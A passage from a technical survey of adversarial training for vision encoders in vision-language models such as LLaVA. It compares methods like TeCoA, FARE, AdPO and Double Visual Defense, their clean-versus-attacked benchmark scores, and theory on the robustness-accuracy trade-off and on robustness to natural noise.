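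Schlarmann and colleagues point out two weaknesses in TeCoA that matter for larger models. It trains against a fixed list of class names, so it doesn't protect the encoder's handling of concepts outside that list. It also relies on the cosine, which ignores a vector's length. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) have the same cosine with every sentence's vector, so TeCoA treats them as equal, but they are different inputs to a language model that uses the raw numbers.

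Their own method, FARE, avoids both problems by dropping the text. It keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder, φ₀, and uses the loss

L = max over δ of ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖²

The encoder learns to give the perturbed picture the vector that the original CLIP gave the clean one. No labels are necessary, so any collection of pictures would do. The loss also protects clean pictures, because δ = 0 is among the perturbations the maximum covers. If the loss falls to zero, φ(x) must equal φ₀(x). (At the start of training, φ and φ₀ are identical and the gradient at δ = 0 is zero, so PGD has to begin from a random perturbation.)

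Schlarmann and colleagues prove that this also preserves CLIP's ability to match pictures with text. For any sentence t,

|cos(φ(x), t) − cos(φ₀(x), t)| ≤ 2 · ‖φ(x) − φ₀(x)‖ / ‖φ₀(x)‖

If a vector of length 10 moves by a distance of 1, its cosine with any sentence's vector changes by at most 0.2. On clean ImageNet pictures, the average squared distance from the original vectors was 47.6 for FARE and 292.7 for TeCoA, both trained with a budget of 4/255.

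FARE computes its loss on one summary vector per image, but LLaVA uses the vectors of individual patches, taken from the encoder's second-to-last layer, so the training protects those patch vectors only indirectly. Schlarmann and colleagues tried including all the vectors in the loss, but this used more memory and computation without improving the results.

*Sim-CLIP* (2024) also works without labels. This Siamese method passes clean and perturbed versions of a picture through two branches with shared weights, and trains them to produce vectors that point in the same direction. An encoder could satisfy this loss by giving every picture the same vector. Siamese methods usually prevent this by treating one branch's output as a constant during each update. Contrastive methods prevent it by comparing each picture with many others, which requires large batches that Sim-CLIP doesn't need.

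Some researchers have kept the text and tried to use it better. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, used the original CLIP as a guide to stop TeCoA-style training from overfitting. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) questions the attack, which normally compares the picture with one hand-written sentence per class. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (October 2026) compares its method with seven earlier ones, including TeCoA and FARE.

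Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, asked which parts of the encoder this kind of training needs to change. They replaced the layers of ordinary CLIP with those of a FARE encoder one by one, starting from the input. On Caltech256, a set of object photographs, replacing the first layer raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 55.0%, and also replacing the attention part of the next block raised it to 80.7%. Replacing the remaining layers added little. On flower photographs, which were not in the training data, replacing more of the deeper layers gradually lowered accuracy on both clean and attacked images.

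The new first layer responded more to coarse patterns and less to fine ones, where small perturbations have their effect. The attention block after it gave nearly the same output whatever the picture showed. R-Adapt, by Nie and colleagues, imitates both effects without changing any of CLIP's weights. It smooths the picture with a Gaussian filter and inserts a fixed signal into the first block. The version that learns this signal uses 2,000 pictures, compared with 1.28 million for FARE. If these two small additions can replace most of what FARE learns, much of the older methods' training probably changed layers that should have been left as they were.

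### Preferences between answers

The losses of TeCoA and FARE compare vectors, but users care about the answer. *AdPO* (Liu, Gui and colleagues, 2025) puts a language model behind the encoder and trains on its answers. It adapts direct preference optimisation, which makes a model more likely to give a preferred answer and less likely to give a rejected one.

For each picture x, PGD first finds a perturbed version x′ whose vector is as far as possible from the original, as in FARE. The model then describes both pictures. Its description of the clean picture, y⁺, becomes the preferred answer, and its description of the perturbed one, y⁻, the rejected answer. With π for the probability the model gives an answer and π₀ for the probability before training, the first loss is

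L_P = −log σ( β · log[π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β · log[π(y⁻ | x′) / π₀(y⁻ | x′)] )

where σ(a) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵃ) and β is 0.1. Before any training both ratios are 1, so the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If the first logarithm rises to 2 and the second falls to −3, the loss drops to 0.47.

This loss discourages the wrong answer to a perturbed picture but never rewards the right one. A second loss does that, by raising the probability of y⁺ given x′:

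L_A = −log π(y⁺ | x′)

The total loss is L_P + λ · L_A, with λ set to 1. Since L_A rewards correct answers under attack, a larger λ should favour robustness over clean performance, but the 2025 paper is inconsistent about the direction of the effect. Plain training on fixed answers tends to overfit, so the conference version, *AdPO* (2026), replaces L_A with dynamic fine-tuning, which gives less weight to words to which the model assigns low probability.

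AdPO's preference loss has a weaker mathematical basis than direct preference optimisation, the method it comes from. Direct preference optimisation compares two answers to the same input. Its derivation contains a term that depends only on the input, and this term cancels when the two inputs are identical. AdPO compares answers to different images, so the term should remain, but the loss omits it. The loss may still be a useful training signal, but the original proof doesn't cover it.

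AdPO changes only the image encoder. During training, the language model only needs to turn vectors into answers, so Liu and colleagues used a small one with 450 million parameters. They then moved the trained encoder into LLaVA and OpenFlamingo. They report that training takes about as long as with the earlier methods.

### Adversarial pretraining

Instead of repairing a finished CLIP, researchers can train the encoder on perturbed pictures from the beginning. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, did this with AdvXL, using up to a billion pictures and captions from the web. Web pictures have no class labels, so AdvXL uses CLIP's contrastive loss, in which each picture has to match its own caption better than the others in a batch of n pairs, and each caption its own picture:

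L = −(1/2n) Σ [ log( e^s(i, i) / Σ e^s(i, j) ) + log( e^s(i, i) / Σ e^s(j, i) ) ]

The outer sum runs over i and the inner sums run over j. The term s(i, j) is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of perturbed image i and caption j, divided by a learned temperature. The text encoder comes from an existing CLIP-style model and stays frozen. The loss closely resembles TeCoA's, but it uses the captions of millions of web images instead of 1,000 class names.

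At this scale, the main problem is the amount of compute PGD needs. AdvXL's standard schedule therefore begins with images of 112 by 112 pixels and one attack step, and finishes with a short stage at 224 by 224 pixels and three steps. The smaller images have a quarter as many patches, and training with one attack step takes two passes instead of four, so each image in the long first stage needs about an eighth as much compute as in the final stage.

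Wang and colleagues tested these shortcuts on ImageNet. Shrinking the images lowered accuracy under attack by 2 points. Hiding a random three quarters of the patches saved as much compute but lowered accuracy under attack by 8 points. Using one attack step instead of three in the first stage made no difference after the final stage. They estimate that training their largest model with full-size images and strong attacks throughout would have taken about 20 times as much compute.

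Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, built on this recipe, again with a frozen text encoder. They mixed web captions with machine-written ones in equal parts and added a loss for writing captions, which had improved both clean and attacked performance in early tests. Training had three stages, in which both the pictures and the attacks grew:

| Picture size | Attack steps | Budget | Pictures, counting repeats |
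|---|---|---|---|
| 112 × 112 | 2 | 4/255 | 5.12 billion |
| 224 × 224 | 3 | 4/255 | 512 million |
| 336 × 336 | 4 | 8/255 | 128 million |

### Training the language model as well

The second half of Double Visual Defense is adversarial instruction tuning. LLaVA normally learns to follow instructions by predicting the words of example answers to questions about pictures. In the adversarial version, PGD changes the picture to make the correct words less likely, and the model learns to predict them anyway:

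min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of −Σ log p(y_t | x + δ, question, earlier words) ], summed over the words y_t of the answer

The attack now goes through the encoder, the projector and the language model together, as a real attacker's would. To save memory, Wang and colleagues (2025) used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the language model's original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. They also trained the image encoder, at a twentieth of the normal learning rate. One version used three attack steps and a budget of 4/255, and another used five steps and 8/255.

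This works only if the encoder is already robust. When training started from ordinary CLIP, the model broke down completely. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) reports the same problem. Adversarial tuning on top of ordinary CLIP cut LLaVA's average CIDEr score, which measures agreement with captions written by people, from 100.3 to 54.8 on clean pictures and left it with no robustness to the paper's strongest attack. One likely reason is that a small perturbation can move ordinary CLIP's vectors almost anywhere, so the perturbed vectors contain little reliable information about the picture and the language model learns to ignore them.

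The two papers differ on whether the encoder should keep learning at this stage. When Malik and colleagues kept training it, the caption score under their strongest attack fell from 43.5 to 35.1, so they recommend freezing it and training only the projector and the language model. The very low learning rate in Double Visual Defense may have avoided most of this damage. Malik and colleagues also found that using attacks during instruction tuning was enough. Adding them to the earlier stage, which trains only the projector, required more computation and brought almost no benefit.

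### Swapping the encoder or training the whole model

A replacement encoder has to produce vectors that the existing projector and language model can use. FARE therefore stays close to the original CLIP, and Malik and colleagues argue that this limits how robust it can become. They instead put AdvXL encoders into LLaVA and retrained the projector and language model on unperturbed data. The resulting model was more robust than LLaVA with FARE.

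The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of staying close to CLIP, because the AdvXL encoders were also trained on far more images. A third encoder in the same experiments was adversarially trained on ImageNet alone, with no requirement to resemble CLIP, and it did worse than FARE under the strongest attack. It was also smaller, but the result suggests that the pretraining data matter more than not having to match CLIP's vectors.

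Because retraining LLaVA takes a lot of compute, Malik and colleagues first screen candidate encoders with a test that takes less. They fit a single matrix that maps an encoder's vectors as closely as possible to CLIP's, then measure how well the mapped vectors classify perturbed images. AdvXL encoders did well on this test and encoders trained only on ImageNet did poorly, and they ranked in the same order when used in the full models.

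The methods differ enormously in cost:

| | What changes | Pictures, counting repeats | Attack steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA, original settings | Image encoder | 12.8 million | 2 |
| FARE | Image encoder | 2.6 million | 10 |
| AdPO | Image encoder | 2.6 million | 10 |
| AdvXL, largest models | New image encoder | 5.2 billion | 2, then 3 |
| Double Visual Defense, pretraining | New image encoder | 5.8 billion | 2, then 3, then 4 |
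| Double Visual Defense, instruction tuning | Projector, added matrices, encoder | LLaVA's instruction data | 3 or 5 |

FARE needs 11 passes for each of its 2.6 million images, or about 28 million in all. That is about 0.2% of the 12.8 billion passes in CLIP's own training, which matches the figure Schlarmann and colleagues give. The pretraining in Double Visual Defense, counted the same way and adjusted for image size, takes about 7.3 billion passes, some 260 times as many as FARE, and uses a larger encoder. This pretraining took about a week on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips.

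Instruction tuning uses far fewer images, but each pass takes more computation because every attack step runs through a language model more than 20 times the size of CLIP's image encoder. Low-rank adaptation reduces the number of weights to update but doesn't shorten these passes. Instruction tuning the version with five attack steps took about a day and a half on 32 GPUs.

Once a robust encoder has been trained, others can reuse it, but they can't simply swap it into a model built around a different encoder. Many newer models also adjust their encoder during training, so a ready-made robust CLIP no longer fits them. Schlarmann and colleagues suggest applying FARE to such a model's own encoder after the rest of its training. The 2026 version of AdPO includes tests on one model without CLIP, Qwen2.5-VL.

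## What adversarial training gains under attack and costs on clean inputs

Adversarial training makes vision-language models much harder to fool, but it usually lowers their scores on clean images. The loss varies widely between methods. Researchers disagree about whether some loss is unavoidable or better methods and more data could remove it.

### Clean and attacked scores in LLaVA

In the most informative comparison, Malik and colleagues built the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5-7B around different image encoders. They scored captions on two datasets with CIDEr and answers on four question sets by accuracy, using 500 random pictures from each. Their attacker has access to all the model's weights. The strongest attack runs an improved version of PGD for 100 steps against several reference answers, then runs again at higher numerical precision on any pictures that still get good answers.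 Its perturbation limit of 8/255 is twice the one used to train the encoders.

| Image encoder | Captions: clean / attacked | Questions: clean / attacked | Questions about text, clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 100.3 / 1.1 | 54.6% / 0% | 42.9% |
| FARE | 87.6 / 13.0 | 48.5% / 14.2% | 31.0% |
| Sim-CLIP | 85.6 / 11.2 | 46.4% / 13.1% | 24.9% |
| AdvXL-H, web pairs, then ImageNet | 82.9 / 32.9 | 44.6% / 21.3% | 21.0% |
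| AdvXL-L, web pairs only | 96.1 / 41.6 | 51.9% / 25.9% | 39.0% |

The last column shows results on TextVQA, one of the four question sets. Its questions are about text in pictures. L and H are encoder sizes, and H is the larger.

With ordinary CLIP, the model got every question wrong under attack, which is worse than ignoring the picture, because a model can guess the answers to many yes-or-no questions. FARE loses 12.8 CIDEr points on clean pictures and gains 11.9 under this attack, but its captions under attack still score only 13 and are mostly wrong. The AdvXL-L encoder, which was trained on perturbed web pictures from the start, loses 4.2 points and gains 40.5, though its score under attack is still less than half its clean score.

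Adversarial training looks better against weaker attacks. When Malik and colleagues ran the attack once, against a single reference answer and with a budget of 4/255, captions scored 9.6 with CLIP, 55.0 with FARE and 81.5 with AdvXL-L. The strength of the search matters as much as the budget. At 8/255, FARE scored 39.0 under the single attack and 13.0 under the strongest one, a drop of two thirds. An attacked score is therefore an upper limit on robustness, since a stronger attack could lower it.

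### Reading text suffers most

FARE's accuracy loss on clean images varies widely across benchmarks. It lost 28% of CLIP's accuracy on TextVQA, 11% on the general questions of VQAv2, and 7% on OK-VQA, which requires outside knowledge. It lost none on VizWiz, which uses photographs taken by blind people.

These results fit how adversarial training changes the encoder. FARE's first layer responds less to fine patterns, including the thin strokes of letters, so it may affect reading much as a mild blur would. VizWiz photographs are often already blurred, which could explain why FARE loses nothing on them, although Malik and colleagues did not test this.

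The choice of training pictures seems to matter even more. One version of AdvXL-H was trained only on perturbed web pictures with captions, while the other was then adversarially fine-tuned on ImageNet. The first scored 42.3% on TextVQA, almost the same as ordinary CLIP, and the second scored 21.0%. The second version's average caption score was also lower, at 82.9 versus 100.0 on clean pictures and 32.9 versus 44.2 under the strongest attack. If the two versions are otherwise alike, the ImageNet fine-tuning halved the model's TextVQA score without making it more robust. ImageNet's labels name objects, so training on them does little to make an encoder preserve information about writing.

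Adversarial training also made models report more objects that weren't in clean images. On POPE, which asks whether a given object is in a picture, the F1 score fell from 86.4 with CLIP to 83.4 with AdvXL-L and 77.1 with FARE. F1 accounts for both missed objects and false alarms.

### Why the language side needs a hardened encoder

Adversarial training of the projector and language model fails when the vision encoder is ordinary CLIP. It cut the clean caption score to 54.8 and clean question-answering accuracy from 54.6% to 36.6%. It left the model unprotected against the strongest attack, and even under the weaker attack at 4/255, the caption score fell from 9.6 to 3.3.

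For example, suppose the encoder outputs +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, and an attacker can turn either value into the other. The language model then receives −1 for attacked cats and +1 for attacked dogs. If it learns to reverse its answers, the attacker can defeat it by leaving the pictures unchanged. Its safest strategy is to ignore the encoder and guess from the question, so its answers to clean pictures become guesses too. Suppose instead that a hardened encoder limits the attacker to shifting the output by at most 0.4. Cats then score at least 0.6 and dogs at most −0.6, so the language model can learn to answer correctly across both ranges.

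Measurements by Malik and colleagues support this explanation. They compared the vectors that the projector passes to the language model for clean and attacked pictures. The cosine similarity was 0.53 with ordinary CLIP and about 0.95 with a hardened encoder and adversarial training of the language side.

The same training brought modest gains under attack when applied on top of AdvXL-L. Under the strongest attack, caption scores rose from 41.6 to 43.5 and question-answering accuracy from 25.9% to 30.2%. On clean pictures, caption scores fell from 96.1 to 92.1 and question-answering accuracy from 51.9% to 49.4%. The question-answering gain under attack is probably real, because it appeared on all four datasets. The caption gain is less certain, because it is under two points and comes from 1,000 pictures.

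### A model in which the trade-off is unavoidable

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a case in which no amount of data or computation can remove the cost. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a classifier has to predict it from d + 1 features:

x₁ = y with probability p, and −y otherwise

x₂, …, x_{d+1} are each drawn from a normal distribution with mean η · y and variance 1

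The first feature usually matches the label. Each of the others is only weakly related to the label, but their average predicts it very well. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the average has a mean of 0.03 · y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time.

An attacker who can change every feature by ε = 2η, here 0.06, can shift the mean of the weak features from 0.03 · y to −0.03 · y. Their average then gives the wrong label 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot change its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right with probability p, with or without the attack.

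For any classifier with clean accuracy 1 − δ, Tsipras and colleagues prove that

accuracy under attack ≤ δ · p / (1 − p)

If p = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, the strong feature is misleading in 5% of clean cases and the classifier is wrong in 1% of all cases. It can therefore be wrong in at most a fifth of the misleading cases. In the rest, it has to follow the weak features instead of the strong one.

The attacker exploits this by reversing the weak features. In the 95% of cases where the strong feature is right, the resulting input looks exactly like a clean input from the other class whose strong feature is misleading. The classifier follows the weak features in at least four fifths of such inputs, so under attack it is right in at most a fifth of the 95%, or 19%. The remaining 5% of cases cannot raise this limit. The limit is 76% for a classifier with 96% clean accuracy and 95% for one with 95%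 clean accuracy, which the strong feature alone achieves. In this model, raising clean accuracy from 95% to 99% therefore lowers the limit on accuracy under attack from 95% to 19%.

More data would not help, because the conflict is in the features. Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in real image classifiers. With few training examples, adversarial training sometimes improved clean accuracy, especially on handwritten digits, because it worked like extra data. As the training set grew, the robust models' clean accuracy fell below that of ordinary models.

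### Natural error and boundary error

A model can fail under attack because it was already wrong about the clean picture, or because it was right but too close to changing its answer. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, separate the two:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of clean inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share of clean inputs that it gets right but that are within ε of its decision boundary, where its answer changes.

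In one example of this trade-off, the input is a single number between 0 and 1. The labels alternate in stripes of width ε, so every input lies within ε of a stripe with the other label. A classifier that follows the stripes has a natural error of 0 and a boundary error of 100%. One that always predicts "positive" has a natural error of 50% and a boundary error of 0, so it is more robust but less accurate on clean inputs.

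The same split is useful for real models. Wang and colleagues, in their tests of Double Visual Defense, measured accuracy on ImageNet with no task-specific training at test time. The boundary error below is the clean accuracy minus the accuracy under attack at 4/255:

| | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 23.4% | 76.6% | 100% |
| TeCoA | 25.1% | 32.4% | 57.5% |
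| FARE | 29.2% | 35.4% | 64.6% |
| Double Visual Defense | 25.2% | 14.8% | 40.0% |

The boundary errors are approximate because the attacks covered only 1,000 pictures and may have missed some harmful perturbations. The models differ mainly in boundary error, and their natural errors are within six points of each other.

However, TeCoA's small natural error is misleading. TeCoA was trained on ImageNet's labels, and its clean accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult photographs, was 19.8%, compared with 77.5% for CLIP. Some of that loss may come from fine-tuning on a narrow dataset, which could lower accuracy even without attacks. The comparison doesn't show how much, because it doesn't include a version of CLIP fine-tuned the same way on unperturbed pictures.

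Zhang and colleagues turned their analysis into a training method, TRADES. For a score f(x) whose sign gives the predicted class, it minimises the average of

φ( f(x) · y ) + max over x′ of φ( f(x) · f(x′) / λ )

where x′ is any input within ε of x, and φ is a loss that is large when its argument is negative. The first term penalises wrong answers to clean inputs. The second penalises a change of answer under attack, whatever the right label is. A smaller λ gives more weight to robustness. In the stripes example, a very large λ leads to the classifier that follows the stripes and a very small one to the classifier that always answers "positive". FARE's loss applies a similar idea to vectors instead of scores.

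### Are real pictures like these examples?

Both examples assume that a permitted perturbation can make an input look as though it belongs to the other class. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) challenges this assumption for real pictures, finding that pictures from different classes in four image datasets are much further apart than the usual perturbation budgets.

Separation of this kind guarantees that a robust and accurate classifier exists. Suppose any two pictures from different classes differ by at least 2r in some pixel value, and a classifier gives each input the class of the nearest known picture. If every pixel of a known picture changes by less than r, the picture is still more than r from every picture in another class, by the triangle inequality, so the classifier still gives the right answer. For a perturbation budget of 8/255, a separation of a little over 16/255,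 or about 6% of the brightness range, is enough.

The argument applies well to reading, the ability that suffers most. A printed "5" and a printed "6" differ by nearly the full brightness range at some pixels, so a change of 8/255 cannot turn one into the other unless the writing is very faint. FARE's lower score on TextVQA therefore probably comes from its training rather than from a limit in the images.

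But a classifier can exist without anyone knowing how to train it. The nearest-picture rule works for pictures in its collection, but a useful model has to recognise new ones, and two photographs of the same dog can have very different pixels. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) argues that the difficulty is in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and that the amount of training data is important. Its experiments mostly use networks whose output provably cannot change faster than their input. These networks have a guaranteed minimum accuracy under attack, but they are quite different from CLIP.

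Tsipras and colleagues also anticipated part of the objection. They argue that even if a perfect robust classifier exists, current models may owe some of their accuracy to fragile features, and robust training will reduce accuracy by removing them. The two positions are compatible, because separation means the loss isn't inevitable for these datasets but doesn't provide a way to avoid it.

The AdvXL results suggest that data matters a great deal. LLaVA's average clean caption score was 100.0 with the larger AdvXL encoder, which trained only on image-text pairs from the web, and 100.3 with ordinary CLIP. Adversarial training may still have lowered the clean score, because the AdvXL encoder is larger than CLIP's and trained on different data. An ordinary encoder of the same size, trained on the same data, might have scored higher.

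### Attempts to shrink the cost

Several newer methods report better clean and attacked scores than FARE, but the comparisons often change much more than the method:

| Comparison | Training pictures | Encoder |
|---|---|---|
| AdPO and FARE | The same 1.28 million, used twice | Same size and picture resolution |
| R-Adapt and FARE | 2,000 against 1.28 million | Same size |
| AdvXL-L and FARE, in tests by Malik and colleagues | Web-scale data against ImageNet | Same size and picture resolution |
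| Double Visual Defense and FARE | 5.8 billion against 2.6 million, counting repeats | Larger, with higher-resolution pictures |
| AdvXL-L with and without adversarial training of the language side | The same | Same encoder |

The comparison between AdPO and FARE is the fairest. Both use the same pictures, budgets and number of attack steps, and Liu and colleagues report similar training times, although AdPO also runs a small language model. Adversarial training of the language side is a fair test in data but not in computation, because its three attack steps roughly quadruple the computation per update. R-Adapt uses far less data than FARE, so extra data cannot explain its advantage. In the other two comparisons, the newer encoder has a large advantage in data and computation.

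The data gap exists partly because FARE's total leaves out the training of the CLIP model it starts from. That training took 12.8 billion passes through the encoder. Double Visual Defense took about 18 billion, but most used images with a quarter of the usual number of pixels, so the total is equivalent to roughly 7.3 billion passes at 224 by 224 pixels, though through a larger encoder. Anyone who already has CLIP avoids the cost of its training, but a company training a new encoder would have to pay for large-scale training with either method.

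### AdPO's gains on equal data

In LLaVA, AdPO lowered the CIDEr score on clean COCO captions about half as much as FARE did. The score was 115.5 with ordinary CLIP, 102.4 with FARE and 109.2 with AdPO, both trained with a perturbation budget of 4/255. Under attack at that budget, FARE scored 40.9 and AdPO 47.8. AdPO also came closer than FARE to CLIP's clean scores in OpenFlamingo, whose language model and architecture differ from those that Liu and colleagues used in training.

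The gains on question answering are smaller. Clean accuracy on TextVQA was 37.1% with CLIP, 27.6% with FARE and 30.0% with AdPO, so AdPO recovered only a quarter of the accuracy lost with FARE. Under attack, AdPO scored 10.1% on TextVQA and FARE scored 10.9%. On VQAv2, AdPO scored 32.4% under attack and FARE scored 30.5%. With 500 pictures per dataset, differences of one or two points could easily be chance. Malik and colleagues also found AdPO better than FARE, but report that both were similarly limited under their strongest attack.

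### Double Visual Defense

Wang and colleagues report much larger gains. The table shows scores on clean pictures and under attack at 8/255. "Pretraining only" means LLaVA uses their robust encoder with ordinary instruction tuning. The models in the last two rows add adversarial instruction tuning, with different perturbation budgets.

| | COCO captions: clean / attacked | VQAv2: clean / attacked | TextVQA: clean / attacked |
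|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 121.7 / 2.6 | 71.5% / 0% | 37.0% / 0% |
| FARE | 106.8 / 30.4 | 66.4% / 20.7% | 26.2% / 4.2% |
| Pretraining only | 120.1 / 76.4 | 74.8% / 41.1% | 42.7% / 17.7% |
| With tuning at 4/255 | 116.6 / 79.8 | 73.8% / 43.9% | 43.3% / 19.4% |
| With tuning at 8/255 | 108.6 / 81.3 | 69.5% / 52.4% | 38.2% / 22.5% |

The robust encoder appears to beat CLIP by 5.7 points at reading text in clean images, but it takes 336-by-336-pixel images, while the CLIP encoder in this table seems to be the 224-by-224 version. In a separate test with the 336-pixel version of CLIP, ordinary LLaVA scored 46.1% on TextVQA and the model with the robust encoder scored 45.1%, so the advantage becomes a small loss at equal resolution. That is still an impressive result compared with FARE's, but the robust encoder is also larger than CLIP's. To measure fairly how much accuracy adversarial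 training loses on clean images, the robust encoder would have to be compared with an ordinary encoder of the same size trained on the same images.

The last three rows come closer to a controlled experiment because their models start from the same encoder. Compared with ordinary instruction tuning, tuning at 8/255 lowered clean VQAv2 accuracy by 5.3 points and raised accuracy under attack by 11.3. The trade-off was worse for captioning. On COCO, the clean score fell by 11.5 points and the score under attack rose by 4.9. On Flickr30k, another set of captioned photographs, the clean score fell by 14.0 points and the score under attack rose by 0.4.

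Web-scale pretraining also left some large gaps. On EuroSAT satellite images, the encoder's clean accuracy was 37.8%, against 61.4% for CLIP. Its accuracy under attack was only 5.0%, lower than FARE's 11.1%. On ImageNet-A it scored 46.1%, against CLIP's 77.5%. Wang and colleagues point out that CLIP's private training data tends to suit ImageNet-A. An ordinary CLIP-style model trained on public data scored 46.5% there, so much of that gap may be unrelated to robustness.

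In targeted attacks, the attacker tries to make the model write a chosen sentence, such as false medical advice. At 16/255, with only 60 attempts per model, these attacks succeeded every time with ordinary CLIP, 65% of the time with FARE, 27% with TeCoA and 3% with Double Visual Defense tuned at 8/255. A low success rate does not show that a model is useful, because a model whose output barely depends on the image is also hard to attack this way. At the milder 4/255, where no targeted attack on the robust models succeeded, captions written under attack scored 65.2 with TeCoA, 80.4 with FARE and 107.8 with the tuned Double Visual Defense model.

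### R-Adapt and the strength of its test

R-Adapt leaves CLIP's weights unchanged and adds a smoothing filter and a fixed signal near the input. Nie and colleagues report that, averaged over 16 classification datasets, accuracy on clean images was 69.8% for CLIP, 67.0% for R-Adapt and 56.2% for FARE. Under attack at 4/255, R-Adapt scored 57.2% and FARE 52.8%. Under a different attack, PGD at the same budget, FARE was ahead by 0.2 points.

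The clean result is plausible, since almost all of CLIP is unchanged. The attacked scores are harder to believe. FARE lost only 3.4 points under attack in this test. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, the same budget cut its accuracy from 70.8% to 35.4% on ImageNet and from 63.8% to 12.7% on pictures of cars. In the R-Adapt tests, increasing the PGD budget from 1/255 to 4/255 lowered FARE's accuracy by less than a point. It should fall far more than that if the attacker computes each perturbation for the model under test.

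Nie and colleagues may have computed the perturbations on ordinary CLIP and reused them on the other models. They do not describe doing this, but it would explain both oddities. It would also weaken their evidence that robustness is located in the first layers. Perturbations made for ordinary CLIP depend on its first layer, so replacing that layer could make them fail without making the new model hard to attack. Recomputing the attacks against each modified model would show whether it is robust.

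Their tests on complete vision-language models don't resolve it, because they use another attack and leave out FARE. The attack tries to change one object in the model's answer, with a budget of 16/255. R-Adapt raised the share of captions that still named the original object from 21.3% to as much as 85.3% for LLaVA, and from 28.7% to 76.7% for the newer Qwen3-VL-8B. Both models still scored at or near 100% on clean images, but naming a main object is easy, and this measure would miss a loss of fine detail like FARE's on TextVQA.

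These differences in testing make scores under attack almost impossible to compare across papers. For FARE in LLaVA on COCO captions with an attack budget of 4/255, Malik and colleagues report 67.2 under their simpler attack, Wang and colleagues report 52.8, and Liu and colleagues report 40.9. This 26-point spread is larger than most of the improvements reported for new methods.

### Random noise as a defence

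Malik and colleagues also tried a defence that requires no training, in which they added random noise to each picture before ordinary LLaVA processed it. Under their strongest attack, this raised scores from near zero to about the level of the robust models, while scores on clean pictures barely changed. The noise moved the vectors of attacked pictures closer to those of the clean originals, increasing their cosine similarity from 0.53 to 0.71. Adversarial perturbations depend on a precise combination of pixel changes, which random noise disrupts.

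The added noise still protected the model when the attacker knew about it and averaged over many noisy copies while computing the perturbation. It failed against attackers who fully knew the defence and adapted to it. Adding noise helped only a little when the model already had a hardened encoder and an adversarially trained language component, because its vectors for clean and attacked inputs were already similar.

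## Whether adversarial training helps against natural noise

Weather, cheap lenses and file formats damage far more pictures than attackers do. If adversarial training also protected a model against blur, fog and sensor grain, the drop in accuracy it causes on clean pictures would be easier to justify. Researchers have reported both gains and losses, depending on the kind of damage, the perturbation budget and the network.

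### A small budget and much larger noise

One way to compare an attack with noise is by length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. An attacker who moves all 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 colour picture by the full 4/255 produces a change of length

(4/255) · √150,528 ≈ 6.1

Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a typical length of

0.1 · √150,528 ≈ 38.8

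which is more than six times as long. About seven eighths of the values move by more than 4/255. Even the mildest Gaussian noise in VLM-RobustBench, with a standard deviation of 0.02, has a length of 7.8.

Adversarial training therefore prepares a network for a small region around each picture, and almost every noisy picture lies outside that region. It isn't obvious that protection inside the region should extend that far.

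Whether noise changes the network's answer depends on the noise's direction as well as its length. Noise spreads over all 150,528 dimensions, and the distance it moves the picture along any single direction has a standard deviation of only 0.1. A noisy picture can therefore be 38.8 away from the original but only about 0.1 closer to the boundary where the network's answer changes.

### From errors in noise to errors nearby

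Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used this geometry to connect the two kinds of robustness. A linear classifier has a flat boundary, so the chance that noise crosses it depends only on the boundary's distance d and the noise's standard deviation σ. If the classifier gets a share μ of the noisy copies of a picture wrong, then

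d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. For a share of 1% it is −2.33, so with σ = 0.1 the nearest error is 0.23 away. On CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, noisy copies lie about 5.54 from the original. A linear classifier that fails on only 1% of those copies therefore also fails on some picture 24 times closer.

By this formula, if training moved the boundary from 0.23 to 0.46, the error rate in the same noise would fall from 1% to about two in a million. So in principle, protection against tiny perturbations could help against noise many times longer.

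Real networks have curved boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on classifiers for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each picture, they found the noise level σ at which the classifier got 1% of noisy copies wrong, and compared it with the distance to the nearest error that PGD could find. Most pictures came close to the linear prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors further away than predicted. Adversarial training and training on Gaussian noise each increased both σ and the distance, but adversarial training had the larger effect on distance and the smaller effect on σ.

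One of their examples shows both the strength and the limits of the flat-boundary picture. An ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle. The formula predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189. When the attack could aim for any wrong class, it found an error at 0.024. If the boundary were flat at that distance, noise would cross it in about 38% of copies. Unless the network misclassified that many copies, its boundary there must have been far from flat.

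Their second argument uses the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality and needs no assumption about the network. Suppose a share μ of noisy pictures, below one half, falls in the region where the network is wrong. Whatever the shape of that region, at least half of all noisy pictures then lie within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. A flat boundary reaches this limit exactly. A network therefore has to make fewer errors in noise to keep them further from noisy pictures than this limit.

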